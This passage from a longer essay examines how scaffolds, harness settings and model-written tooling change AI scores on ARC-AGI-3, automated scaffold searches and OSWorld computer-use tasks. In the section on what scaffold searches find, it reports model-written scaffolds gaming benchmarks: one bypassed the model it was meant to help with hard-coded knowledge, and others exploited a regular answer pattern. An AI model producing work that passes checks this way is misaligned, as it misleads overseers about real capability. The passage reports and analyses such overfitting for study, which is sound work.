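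The Duke team's next scaffold did score on BP35. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the scaffold averaged 97.4% across the 25 public games, counting the better run where a game was run twice. A zero on any one game would have limited the average to 96%, so the score on BP35 must have been at least a third. BP35 cost $298 of the roughly $1,500 spent on a full run. Both the model and the scaffold had changed since March, so the result does not show which of them made the difference.

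### What the official test threw away

In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games. This puzzled the company, because the same model had solved long-standing problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the official scaffold.

After every action, that scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning, the text it writes before its visible reply. The model could still see its past moves and the short notes in its replies. The scaffold also dropped the oldest part of the record once it exceeded 175,000 characters. Each grid takes up 64 × 64 = 4,096 characters, so the record had room for only about 42 grids. Even the shortest games that Fox and colleagues' agents regularly finished took more than 150 actions, so a model would have lost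 its early discoveries long before the end.

OpenAI reran the test with two settings it uses in its own products. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private reasoning from one step to the next. Compaction summarises old context when the conversation grows too long, instead of deleting it. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol went from 13.3% to 38.3% while writing about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. In one game where no leading model had passed the first level under the official conditions, Sol now finished all six levels, so the improvement was not only in how few moves it used.

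The finding also casts doubt on an earlier diagnosis. In *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize described models that finished a level without learning anything they could use on the next, and took this as a sign that they had not understood the game. But a model that lost all its reasoning after every move might fail in much the same way. Forgetting is a less natural explanation for another failure ARC Prize described, in which GPT-5.5 mistook the game ls20 for the arcade game Breakout and wasted its moves testing the wrong ideas.

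### Astra at six levels of effort

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize tested it in two harnesses and published the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's features for managing context, which for Astra are retained reasoning and compaction. The table shows scores on the semi-private games, the adapter's gain in percentage points, and the cost of each run to the nearest thousand dollars.

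| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Gain | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $50,000 | $23,000 |

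With the Standard harness, Astra scored 45 points more at maximum effort than at low effort. With the adapter, all six scores were within about three points of each other. That spread could easily be due to chance, because ARC Prize runs each test only once. At low effort, the adapter added 80 points. With the adapter and no reasoning effort, Astra scored 34 points more than it did at maximum effort without the adapter, and the run cost less.

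Keeping the record of the game thus mattered far more than thinking hard about each move. OpenAI's account of Sol suggests this is because a model that has lost its reasoning must interpret the game from scratch every turn, which it does better with more effort. Once it can build on its earlier conclusions, it seems to need only a little thought per move.

Most of the gap came from games that Astra could not finish without the adapter. Astra played 55 semi-private games at six effort levels, making 330 combinations, and its scores with the adapter imply that it finished nearly all of them. But ARC Prize counted only 167 combinations, including public games, that Astra solved with both the adapter and the Standard harness. Astra must therefore have left at least about half of the semi-private combinations unfinished with the Standard harness.

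Oddly, the bottom row of the table shows that Astra scored twice as high with the Standard harness when its reasoning was off as it did at low effort. This may be because a model without private reasoning does more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps. With reasoning off, the adapter should also have little private reasoning to retain, but it still added more than 60 points. Compaction or a fuller record of past moves may account for most of that gain. OpenAI and ARC Prize both report scores only for the two settings together, so their results don't show how much each contributed.

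### Testing the memory explanation

Fox and colleagues used a different method that isolated the effect of memory more cleanly. They gave some coding agents a log of every move and grid, which the agents could search with code, and gave others the same tools but no log. Agents without the log could still save their own notes. Every agent had up to 500 actions per game.

The log raised scores on the public games by an average of 18 percentage points across three models. GPT-5.5's score rose from 24.0% to 41.2%. The log helped most in games where a player cannot work out the rules from the current grid. In m0r0, a maze in which the player moves two blocks, GPT-5.5 averaged 34.2% without the log and scored 100% on all five runs with it. In two games where the current grid reveals most of the rules, GPT-5.5 did well with or without the log.

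When Fox and colleagues cut the agent's context from 244,000 tokens to 64,000, its score held up with the log and fell without it. We would expect this if the agents' main problem was losing track of what had happened. The log contained only moves the agent had made and grids it had already seen, so it could not have given the agent the rules.

However, the agents needed suitable tools to use the log. With the log but only file-reading tools, GPT-5.5 scored 23.1%, no better than with the full set of tools and no log. Adding text search and Python raised its score to 38.3%. Some of the improvement therefore depended on software that could process hundreds of thousands of lines, and not only on giving the model access to its earlier reasoning.

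### The model and the scaffold compared

OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, announced the 99.9% score, and many reports compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that the two scores came from different harnesses and that TNW's own coverage had also made the mistake of comparing them. With the Standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%.

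The new model therefore added 55 points, and the new scaffold another 37. But points are a poor guide near the top of the scale, because the scaffold could have added at most 37.3. If we convert the maximum-effort scores to log(p / (1 − p)), as Gundlach and colleagues did with other benchmarks, the scaffold added more than the model, 3.7 compared with 3.0. These figures do not show that one mattered much more than the other.

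The two gains also depended on each other. With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol reached only 38.3%, below the average person, while its successor came close to a perfect score with the same settings. Sol's score was on the public games, which may differ in difficulty from the semi-private ones. ARC Prize's April paper describes the public games as easier, but its current *Official Testing Policy* describes them as harder.

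Models have improved quickly even without the adapter. The best verified score was still only 1.5% at the end of June, according to Karten's *Continual Harness*. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, The Decoder reported in *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the Standard harness, according to an ARC Prize figure quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). A scaffold that had once seemed to make the games nearly impossible was now lowering the best models' scores by 20 or 30 points.

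The top scores are hard to interpret because ARC Prize's *Results* page gives one figure per model without naming the scaffold, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* says only that results use one of the two scaffolds.

| Model | Score on the results page | Scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | Provider Adapter |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.1% | Not stated |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | Probably Provider Adapter, since its Standard score is 79% |
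| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | Not stated |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Probably Standard, since the score predates the adapter results |

Faisal (2026) confirms in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra needed the adapter to score 100%. The two Gemini scores are close to other models' scores with the adapter, but that is not enough to tell which scaffold Gemini used.

### Which test is fair

ARC Prize designed its rules to keep human ingenuity out of the score, and it worries about two kinds of overfitting. Task-specific overfitting occurs when people build a system knowing the public games and then test it on them. To show how little such a score can mean, ARC Prize released a program that gets 100% on the public set by replaying human moves. Domain-specific overfitting occurs when people prepare a system for this type of game, either by training a model on thousands of imitations of the games or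 by writing useful strategies into a scaffold. The official ranking is for systems without such preparation.

Several scaffolds show why the testing rules matter. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what they had seen, and use it to plan. Claude Opus 4.8 played first, Fable 5 replayed any game that scored below 80, and the better score counted. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports 85.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same 25 games, compared with 13.3% in ARC Prize's test, although the budgets differed. The scaffold in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) was developed mostly on the public game ls20, and the paper acknowledges that only private games can directly test how well the approach generalises.

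The annual competition provides such a test, because entries have to play games their builders have never seen. Tufa Labs won in December with 72.56%, Faisal reports. The team had won a prize earlier in the year with a small open model that played by writing Python, much like the Duke scaffold, according to ARC Prize. Another entry used a compressed open model on a single graphics card and scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard. Its developer, Frieder (2026), attributes this result to many design and training choices rather than any single component in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*. Purpose-built systems can evidently carry over to new games of the same kind, which ARC Prize had doubted in March, but that does not make them useful for anything else.

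OpenAI did not develop retained reasoning and compaction for this benchmark. It trains its models to think in private messages that stay in the conversation, and it runs them that way in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. On this view, a test that deletes the messages measures the model under conditions its users rarely meet. Chollet largely accepted the point. As The Decoder reported in *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out scaffolds made for the benchmark but allowed general settings that every customer can use. He admitted that this creates a "potential parity issue" between companies, but thought it acceptable if they clearly report the settings and the cost.

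There was already a dispute about whether the models had been tested under equal conditions. According to The Decoder, it concerned whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered. If it had, part of Opus 5's lead over Sol in July came from the test conditions.

ARC Prize still defends the Standard harness. The harness provides all the information needed to solve each game, lets the model decide what to write down, and is the same for every company. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to succeed under these conditions. Deciding what to record is a useful skill, and anyone who hands a project to a colleague needs it.

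But the comparison with people favours OpenAI's position. The human testers could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier without a scratch pad, so deleting a model's reasoning after each move imposes a handicap that none of them had. The same standard would count against scaffolds that supply a code interpreter, which the testers also lacked. ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses and labels them separately.

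### A released ability, or a handicap removed

Retained reasoning does well on the four tests set out earlier for judging a gain. It adds no information about the games, and it worked on semi-private games that neither the settings' designers nor the public had seen. It helped both Sol and Astra, and Anthropic's equivalent features probably account for much of the difference between Fable 5.2's two scores. The weaker model also scored far below the stronger one. If the settings had supplied the ability, as a calculator does, the two models' scores should have been closer.

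There is less evidence that the benefit extends beyond puzzle games. Fox and colleagues tried their log on NetHack, a dungeon game that can take more than 10,000 moves. They let agents play five times in a row and scored the best attempt. GPT-5.6 averaged 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it. NetHack is very different from the ARC-AGI-3 games, but it is still a game, with a fixed set of commands and a record that software can store in full.

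Astra's result is therefore one of the clearest examples of test conditions hiding a model's ability. It supports Aschenbrenner's forecast less than it seems to, because the forecast depends on removing limits that still hold models back at work. OpenAI's products had already removed the constraint that the benchmark imposed, so lifting it in the benchmark corrected a measurement without giving ChatGPT's users anything new. OpenAI had also trained its models to use retained reasoning, so the ability did not come from the base model alone.

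The history of such techniques fits his argument better. ARC Prize expects the most general ideas from scaffolds to be built into the models, as happened with chain of thought, which began as a prompting technique and became part of OpenAI's o1. If that continues, users will get the benefit without building scaffolds themselves, although adding each idea to the models may still require new training.

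### What a perfect score means

At maximum effort with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after models learned to solve the games, but it now finds that leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game.

ARC Prize said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a full score would not prove general intelligence, and repeated this when Astra nearly achieved one. It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, just as efficiently. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", TNW reported. Every game in the benchmark has fixed rules and a definite goal, and changes only when the player makes a move.

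## Scaffolds that models write for themselves

One objection to hand-built scaffolds is that they contain their designers' knowledge of the tasks. This objection is weaker if a model writes the scaffold, but how much weaker depends on what the model could learn about the tasks while writing it.

### Searching for a better scaffold

*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) named this line of research and introduced one of its first working methods. GPT-4 wrote scaffolds, as short Python programs, for the weaker GPT-3.5 to use.

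1. The researchers start an archive with well-known hand-made designs, such as chain of thought.
2. GPT-4 reads the archive, describes a new design, writes the code and checks twice that the design is really new.
3. The software runs the new scaffold on sample problems and scores it. If the code fails, GPT-4 gets up to five chances to repair it.
4. The scaffold joins the archive with its score, and the loop returns to step 2.

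After 30 rounds of search on a set of mathematics problems, the best scaffold scored 53.4% on separate test problems, against 39.0% for the best hand-made design. The top three scaffolds also beat the hand-made ones on two other sets of mathematics problems. On a reading test, they scored 70 to 72, against 65.8 for the best hand-made design. A scaffold from a search on reading problems scored 79.4. The three mathematics scaffolds showed no clear gain on a broad exam.

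Hu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 had enough knowledge for the mathematics and reading problems but made mistakes that a scaffold could catch. It probably lacked the knowledge for hard science questions, where the gain was small. This pattern fits the idea that scaffolds release existing ability. However, the designs may reflect some of GPT-4's own skill, and some of them used more computation by generating several answers to each question and combining the best.

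### An agent that edits its own code

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent rewrite itself. The agent began with a command line and a simple file editor. The underlying model's parameters never changed. In each round, the system picked an agent from its archive, favouring high scorers with few descendants. That agent read the logs of its own benchmark attempts, proposed a new feature and added it to its own code. The new version stayed in the archive if it could still edit code, even when it scored lower than its parent, because a later version might build on it.

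After 80 rounds of search with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the score on a subset of SWE-bench rose from 20% to 50%. A separate search using Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, raised the score on that benchmark from 14.2% to 30.7%. The researchers then changed the model or the benchmark without searching again.

| Change after the search | Starting agent | Agent from the search |
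|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaces 3.5 | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| o3-mini replaces Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Agent from SWE-bench tries Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Agent from Polyglot tries SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |

An agent found by a search that used only Python exercises also did about as well in other programming languages as one found by a search that used exercises in all the languages. The improvements were therefore not specific to one model, benchmark or language, though all the tests were programming tasks.

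The improvements were fairly ordinary. The starting agent could only view and replace whole files, but later versions could view selected lines and replace a single passage. They also made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best. The 40-point gain for Claude 3.7 Sonnet shows how much the original editor had limited it, but human developers already knew how to fix such problems.

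### Gains outside the search

Newer systems start from stronger models. In *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote scaffolds for other models after reading the code, scores and full logs of earlier candidates. One search produced a method for finding relevant examples among more than 500,000 solved mathematics problems. The method improved results on new olympiad-level problems, including for four models not used in the search. However, an ordinary keyword search provided most of the benefit, scoring only 1.3 points lower.

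Other researchers froze a scaffold after the search and gave it to a different model. *HarnessCompass* (2026) moved a scaffold from GPT-5.4 to Claude Sonnet 4.6, *AutoSaddler* (2026) moved one from Claude Opus 4.6 to the weaker Haiku 4.5, and *SelfSearch* (2026) moved one from DeepSeek V4 Pro to GPT-5.6 Luna. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) kept the models the same but set aside 34 command-line tasks for testing.

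| Experiment | Test | Starting scaffold | Scaffold from the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 200 new mathematics problems, average of five models | 34.1% | 38.8% |
| *HarnessCompass* | Tasks left out of the search, new model | 70.2% | 73.6% |
| *AutoSaddler* | Assistant tasks (GAIA2), weaker model | 30.0% | 35.6% |
| *SelfSearch* | SWE-bench Verified, new model | 75.0% | 76.7% to 79.2% |
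| Wang and colleagues | 34 new command-line tasks, average of three models | 63.2% | 63.2% |

Most of these gains are real but small, and results on command-line tasks conflict. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) found that Meta-Harness raised the success rate from 56.8% to 68.2% on a set that mixed old and new tasks, while a method that rewrites only prompts lowered it to 54.5%. But the set had only 22 tasks, so each task changes the rate by 4.5 points.

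*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest transfer. It extends the Darwin Gödel Machine by letting an agent also rewrite the procedure that proposes changes to the agent. During one search, agents wrote the reward functions used to train a simulated four-legged robot to walk. The researchers then asked for a reward that would raise the robot's body as high as possible, which calls for jumping. The score on this new task rose from 0.06 for the starting agent to 0.37 after the search.

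The improved procedure also carried over to grading olympiad mathematics, where the original procedure had made almost no progress in 50 rounds. It included methods that are useful in many fields, such as keeping a lasting memory and tracking performance. The size of the improvement is harder to interpret, because the starting grader scored zero for giving its answers in the wrong format. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in their test of paper reviewing, where part of the early gain came from learning the format.

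### What the searches actually find

Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, tried to measure how much of such gains is specific to the benchmark. They gave the original scaffold as much computation as the new one, and separately removed any shortcuts they found in the new one. This let them divide each gain into three parts:

gain = overfitting + extra computation + remainder.

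Across 21 searches with clear gains, overfitting accounted for an average of 54% of the gain and extra computation for 14%. The remaining 32% is an upper limit on general improvement, because some shortcuts may have gone undetected.

In the most extreme case, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote scaffolds for a model with 0.8 billion parameters that had to do household tasks in a text game. The success rate rose from 0% to 100%, but the final program never called the small model. It used Opus's knowledge instead, in the form of lists of where objects usually are and fixed recipes for each kind of task. The program also did almost perfectly on new games, so testing on unseen tasks would not have revealed the problem.

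A mathematics benchmark had a different flaw. In 21 of the 35 questions used for the search, one of the options was that another option was correct but a stronger result could be proved, and this was always the right answer. All three search methods that Ding and colleagues tested found the pattern. A small model using one of the resulting scaffolds answered all 53 test questions of this type correctly but only 31% of the others.

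The remainder was much larger on SWE-bench, where it made up more than half of the gain in every search that produced a clear gain. Even there, two of the new scaffolds did worse than the originals on tasks that were not used in the search.

*Elicitation or Expansion?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the new scaffolds let models solve more problems or solve the same ones more reliably. On a test of predicting criminal charges, a scaffold raised a model's single-attempt score by 25 points, but the share of cases it solved at least once in 64 attempts rose by only 3 points. The scaffold seems to have released an ability the model already had, much as reinforcement learning seems to do in mathematics.

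A scaffold can also let a model solve problems that it couldn't solve before. One question required the model to find an article about George Litto, the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The original scaffold repeated the question as its second search and never found the article in 128 attempts. The new scaffold searched for what the model had learned from the first search, and the model answered correctly 122 times. But on the hardest questions of this kind, the new scaffolds barely increased the share that the model could solve at all.

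A search can also produce a scaffold as narrow as a hand-made one. The law scaffold allowed several answers to one question, since a defendant may face several charges. When Kim and colleagues used it to sort bank customers' requests, which each have one correct label, it sometimes made the model give two. Over 64 attempts, the share of requests the model solved was 11 percentage points lower than with the original scaffold.

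### Tools written during a task

A model can also build its scaffold while it works on a task it has never seen. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes an early example, Live-SWE-agent, which creates and revises its own tools while fixing software.

Karten and colleagues' Continual Harness lets a model write its own scaffold for playing games. It starts without hand-made tools for the game, and the model writes its own instructions, a memory of facts and guesses, reusable Python routines called skills, and helpers for particular subtasks. From time to time, a separate model call rereads the record of play and corrects all four. The system got through the early and middle parts of two Pokémon games before the team tried it on the public ARC-AGI-3 games.

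Continual Harness scored 20.5% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the same model scored 8.3% in Hermes, another scaffold that can save skills. In Continual Harness, 62% of the model's actions came from saved skills, while in Hermes it kept rewriting similar programs and almost never saved them. But Hermes finished more levels, 70 against 64. Continual Harness scored higher because it used about 1.5 times as many actions as people on the levels it finished, while Hermes used about 15 times as many. The self-written skills seem to have made play more efficient without helping the model solve more levels. The comparison is imperfect because Hermes could continue for much longer on a level.

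Wang and colleagues ran a better-controlled test on the same 25 games. Every version started from the same strong scaffold and was limited to 2,000 actions. The versions differed only in what the model could change during play.

| Model | Nothing | Memory | Memory, skills and tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43.3% | 59.3% | 77.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 21.1% | 25.9% | 38.2% |

People had built the starting scaffold, but it was the same in the first and last columns, so the difference between them came from what the models wrote. Opus's scores rose on 19 games and fell on four. The models wrote programs to compare successive screens and mark routes, and Terra's score on one game rose from 11.8% to 100%. The stronger model gained more points, which again suggests that the scaffold was not solving the games for it.

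GPT-6 Astra built more elaborate tools when ARC Prize gave it a place to run code. In tu93, a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes. It then added programs for combat, for predicting the guards' patrols, and for checking its predictions against what happened. For other games it wrote its own parsers, simulators and planners. These tools relied on Astra's own understanding of the games. They may not have been necessary, since Astra came close to a perfect score without them.

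Hand-made tools can even hurt a model's performance. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026), the winning team found that its small open model played worse with the team's tools than when it improvised.

### Manuals passed between models

Once a model has worked out a game, another model can use its notes. In *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, Ashpreet Bedi (2026) had GPT-5.6 write a manual for each public game, recording the game's rules, its dangers and any earlier notes that had turned out to be wrong. Gemini 3.7 Flash, a cheaper model, scored 37.3% without the manuals and 96.4% with them. It also wrote a third as many tokens per game with the manuals. Grok 4.6's score rose from 37.4% to 89.3%.

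These gains are much larger than any from the frozen scaffolds, but they are weak evidence of hidden ability. Each manual describes the game the second model is about to play, so it supplies most of what a player is meant to discover. Bedi, whose company makes the software, argues that the manuals convey understanding rather than stored solutions, because Gemini still got stuck on the game with the most notes. That shows only that one manual was not a complete solution. Gemini also won another game in 104 actions where GPT-5.6 had needed 120, which is better evidence because it means Gemini was not simply copying moves.

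The experiment is more relevant to Aschenbrenner's idea of onboarding, because a cheaper model used written experience very well. But a person or a stronger model has to learn each job first and write down what matters.

### What remains of the objection

When a model writes the scaffold, no human designs it, but the scaffold still draws on information about the task. Picking the best of 60 finished scaffolds by score would add at most log₂ 60, or about 6 bits, of information. Real searches use far more information than that. A single evaluation in Meta-Harness can produce 10 million tokens of logs. When Lee and colleagues let the model see only earlier code and scores, the median scaffold scored 34.6% on the search problems. It scored 50.0% when the model could also see the logs.

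The objection therefore still applies to scaffolds found by searching on a benchmark, although it matters less if such searches are cheap. *SelfSearch*, which uses no reward during its search, found a command-line scaffold for $4.03. The scaffold solved 73 of 89 tasks, as many as Codex, the best of nine scaffolds in a public comparison with the same model. On the weak reading of Aschenbrenner's argument, developers have to repeat their work in every field, and automated searches could make that much cheaper.

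Gains made when a model first encounters a task are better evidence for the strong reading, because nobody has tuned the scaffold on earlier runs of the task and the model gets its information by acting, as a person would. The results on ARC-AGI-3 show that some models can build tools from this experience and use them well. On command-line tasks, however, Wang and colleagues found no advantage from revising the scaffold. Models that revised their scaffold for each task averaged 71.8% when they could not see test results, while models that made five attempts with the original scaffold and chose the best averaged 72.3%.

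The difference may be that a simple scaffold is already enough for most command-line tasks, as Wang and colleagues suggest. Feedback probably matters too. A model playing a game sees the effect of every move, but a model writing a report may get no feedback until a client complains. When GPT-5.4 had only its own judgment to guide changes to a shared scaffold, its success rate fell from 75.3% to 69.7%.

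## Computer use: what happened when models were given a screen, mouse and keyboard

Most office software is built for people, so an AI drop-in remote worker must be able to use it as people do. Aschenbrenner expected developers to make this possible "in one fell swoop". Four months later, Anthropic released a model that could operate a computer, so there are now two years of results to compare with his prediction.

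### How a model operates a computer

A computer-use agent is a model that operates a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. The model only reads images and text and writes replies, so other software must carry out its actions. Suppose someone asks an agent to duplicate the last two slides of a presentation.

1. The software takes a screenshot and sends it to the model with the request.
2. The model replies with an action, such as a left click at a point 400 pixels from the left edge of the image and 250 from the top.
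3. The software clicks there, takes a new screenshot and sends it to the model.
4. The model checks what has changed and chooses its next action. The loop continues until the model reports that it has finished.

The version Anthropic now offers developers has 17 tools, including ones for clicking, typing and zooming in on part of the screen. The model can also send several actions in one turn.

The coordinates need care because the software usually shrinks the screenshot first. If the screen is *W* pixels wide and the image is *w* pixels wide, then

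x on the screen = x in the image × (W / w),

and the same applies to height. On a screen 3,840 pixels wide with an image 1,280 pixels wide, the software has to multiply by three, so the click at (400, 250) should land at (1200, 750). If the software skips this step, clicks will miss their targets even when the model has read the screen correctly. Shrinking also removes detail. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) gives the example of a checkbox that is 16 pixels wide on such a screen and only about 5 in the image.

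### From 12% to 86%

The standard test of these agents is OSWorld, which Xie, Zhang and colleagues released in April 2024. It has 369 tasks in real programs, such as web browsers, spreadsheets and image editors, and a script checks the state of the computer at the end of each task. People completed about 72% of the tasks, and the best model completed 12.24%. The models mainly struggled to find the right place on the screen and to work out how the programs operated.

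That October, Anthropic reported that an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 14.9% using only screenshots. PPC Land reported a score of 22.0% in an extended setting. Anthropic had trained the model to use a computer, rather than simply connecting an existing model to one. It says that training Claude to count pixels accurately was "critical", because without this skill the model had difficulty giving mouse commands.

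The same account contains some of the best evidence for Aschenbrenner's prediction. Anthropic trained Claude on only a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, and was surprised by how quickly the skill generalised. Developers so did not have to teach the model every program separately, although the low score shows it still had much to learn.

In July 2025 the benchmark's developers corrected many of its tasks and renamed it OSWorld-Verified. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces their official results. The table shows how four general models scored with a limit of 15, 50 or 100 steps.

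| Model | 15 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 9.1% | 17.2% | 23.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.1% | 35.8% | 35.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31.2% | 43.9% | 41.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.9% | 58.1% | 62.9% |

With a limit of 100 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 72.1% in March 2026, and Claude Fable 5 reached 86.0% in August. Higher step limits explain only part of the rise. Sonnet 4.5 scored higher with 15 steps than Claude 3.7 did with 100, and the two older Claude models did not improve when allowed more than 50. The official entry for Fable 5 is labelled "1m", which probably refers to a context window of a million tokens, but there is no matching entry with a smaller window, so we can't tell whether the larger one helped.

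By June 2026, five leading models scored between 78.7% and 85.4%, according to a table in R&D World (2026). These scores are above the original human average, but the tasks have changed since people attempted them.

### What the OSWorld tasks require

The tasks are also much smaller than most jobs. In a review of the benchmark, Epoch AI reports that most tasks need fewer than ten actions, such as clicks or keyboard commands, and that only 5% need more than 50. The median task took people two minutes. In one typical task, the agent has to fill the background of an open image with green.

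Many tasks also require little use of the mouse. Epoch AI found that an agent could complete about 15% of them with a command line alone, and could replace much of the clicking in another 30% with commands and Python scripts. For example, an agent can use a short program to edit a spreadsheet file and fill each blank cell with the value above it. This is often sensible, but it means a better score may reflect better programming.

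Other changes in the score may be unrelated to skill at using a computer. Epoch AI judged that about 10% of the tasks had serious errors, and about 10% depended on live websites. Many instructions were ambiguous, so agents had to guess what their author meant. After the large revision of July 2025, the developers changed the instructions of about another 10% of the tasks. If those corrections made impossible tasks possible, some of the later improvement came from changes to the test.

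None of this can explain the whole rise. After the main revision, Sonnet 4.5 beat Sonnet 4 by more than 20 points within three months. Epoch AI itself considers it fair to attribute much of the progress to better computer use.

### Pointing and clicking as a trained skill

The official results divide agents into three groups, which helps to show where the gains came from. General models can hold conversations, write code and do other work besides operating computers. Specialised models were trained specifically to operate computers. Agentic frameworks are scaffolds that combine models, often using a general model to plan and a specialised one to find where to click.

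Specialised models scored far higher than general ones in 2025. Two general Qwen models from Alibaba, with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters, scored 3.9% and 5.0% at 100 steps, while the specialised OpenCUA models of the same sizes scored 34.8% and 45.0%. The Qwen models also had a screen and a mouse, so access alone helped them little. The models may have differed in other ways, but a gap of 30 to 40 points between models of equal size is strong evidence that the specialised training mattered.

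The difference between OpenAI's models is smaller. Its specialised computer-use model scored 30.5% at 100 steps and o3 scored 23.0%. At 15 steps the gap was wider, 26.0% against 9.1%, which suggests that o3 wasted more of its steps.

Frameworks helped o3 more than extra steps did. It scored 51.0% with Jedi-7B, a small model trained to locate things on the screen, and 56.0% in a framework called Agent S2.5. Neither setup had a separate channel for running code. Most likely, o3 could already work out what to do in many of the tasks but could not point accurately enough to do it. The frameworks therefore released some of o3's planning ability, but the pointing skill came at least partly from another model's training.

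Newer general models gain less from this help. A framework called Pointer raised Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 72.1% to 81.5%, a gain of 9 points, compared with 33 for o3. High scores are harder to improve, but even on the log(p / (1 − p)) scale used earlier, which allows for this, the gain was little more than a third as large as o3's. Pointer can run code, so part of its gain may come from scripts. The best framework scored 90.2% in July, just ahead of Fable 5 working alone.

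General models have also caught up with specialised ones. In April 2026, Holo3, a specialised model with 35 billion parameters, averaged 80.4% over two runs, more than any general model in the official results at the time. By August, the general models Opus 5 and Fable 5 had passed it. This does not show that general ability had replaced specialised training, because Anthropic had been training its general models to use computers since 2024.

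The skill models gain from training on one operating system evidently transfers to another, but not completely. Epoch AI cites an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which models trained on two operating systems did better on the first than models trained only on the first. But models trained on only one system did worse on the other than models trained directly on it.

### Sharper images and longer thinking

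Some of the remaining gains are easy to get. According to Anthropic's guide to computer use, oversized screenshots are the most common cause of poor clicking, and shrinking them before sending them helps more than almost any other adjustment. The Claude 4.6 models accept images of up to 1.15 million pixels, while Opus 4.7 accepts up to 3.75 million and works noticeably better at the higher resolution. Letting the model zoom in on part of the screen before it clicks helps with small targets. Two other popular tricks, cutting the image into tiles and drawing a coordinate grid over it, did not consistently help in Anthropic's tests.

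Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports an indirect test of zooming. On a set of questions about specialised charts, Opus 5 scored 29.6% when it saw only the image and 83.0% when it could also crop the image and run code. Opus 4.8's score rose from 17.0% to 75.0%. Cropping adds no information to the image, so these models could probably read many of the charts once they saw them clearly. This fits well with the idea that removing constraints releases ability, although the models may have used code to do some of the measuring.

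Longer thinking helped less on short tasks. Anthropic found that the Claude 4.6 models nearly reached their best success rate at medium effort and were no more accurate at maximum effort than at high effort. Anthropic's explanation is that most steps consist of finding the right button, which requires more perception than reasoning. Changing the model helped more. On OSWorld-Verified, Opus 4.7 at low effort scored about as well as Sonnet 4.6 at maximum effort, using about a tenth of the tokens.

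Even this comparison does not isolate the effect of better reasoning, because Opus 4.7 also accepts sharper images. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use* (2025) notes that such tests are generally sensitive to the agent's environment and instructions. Differences of a few points between companies' results are therefore weak evidence about their models.

### Jobs that take people more than an hour

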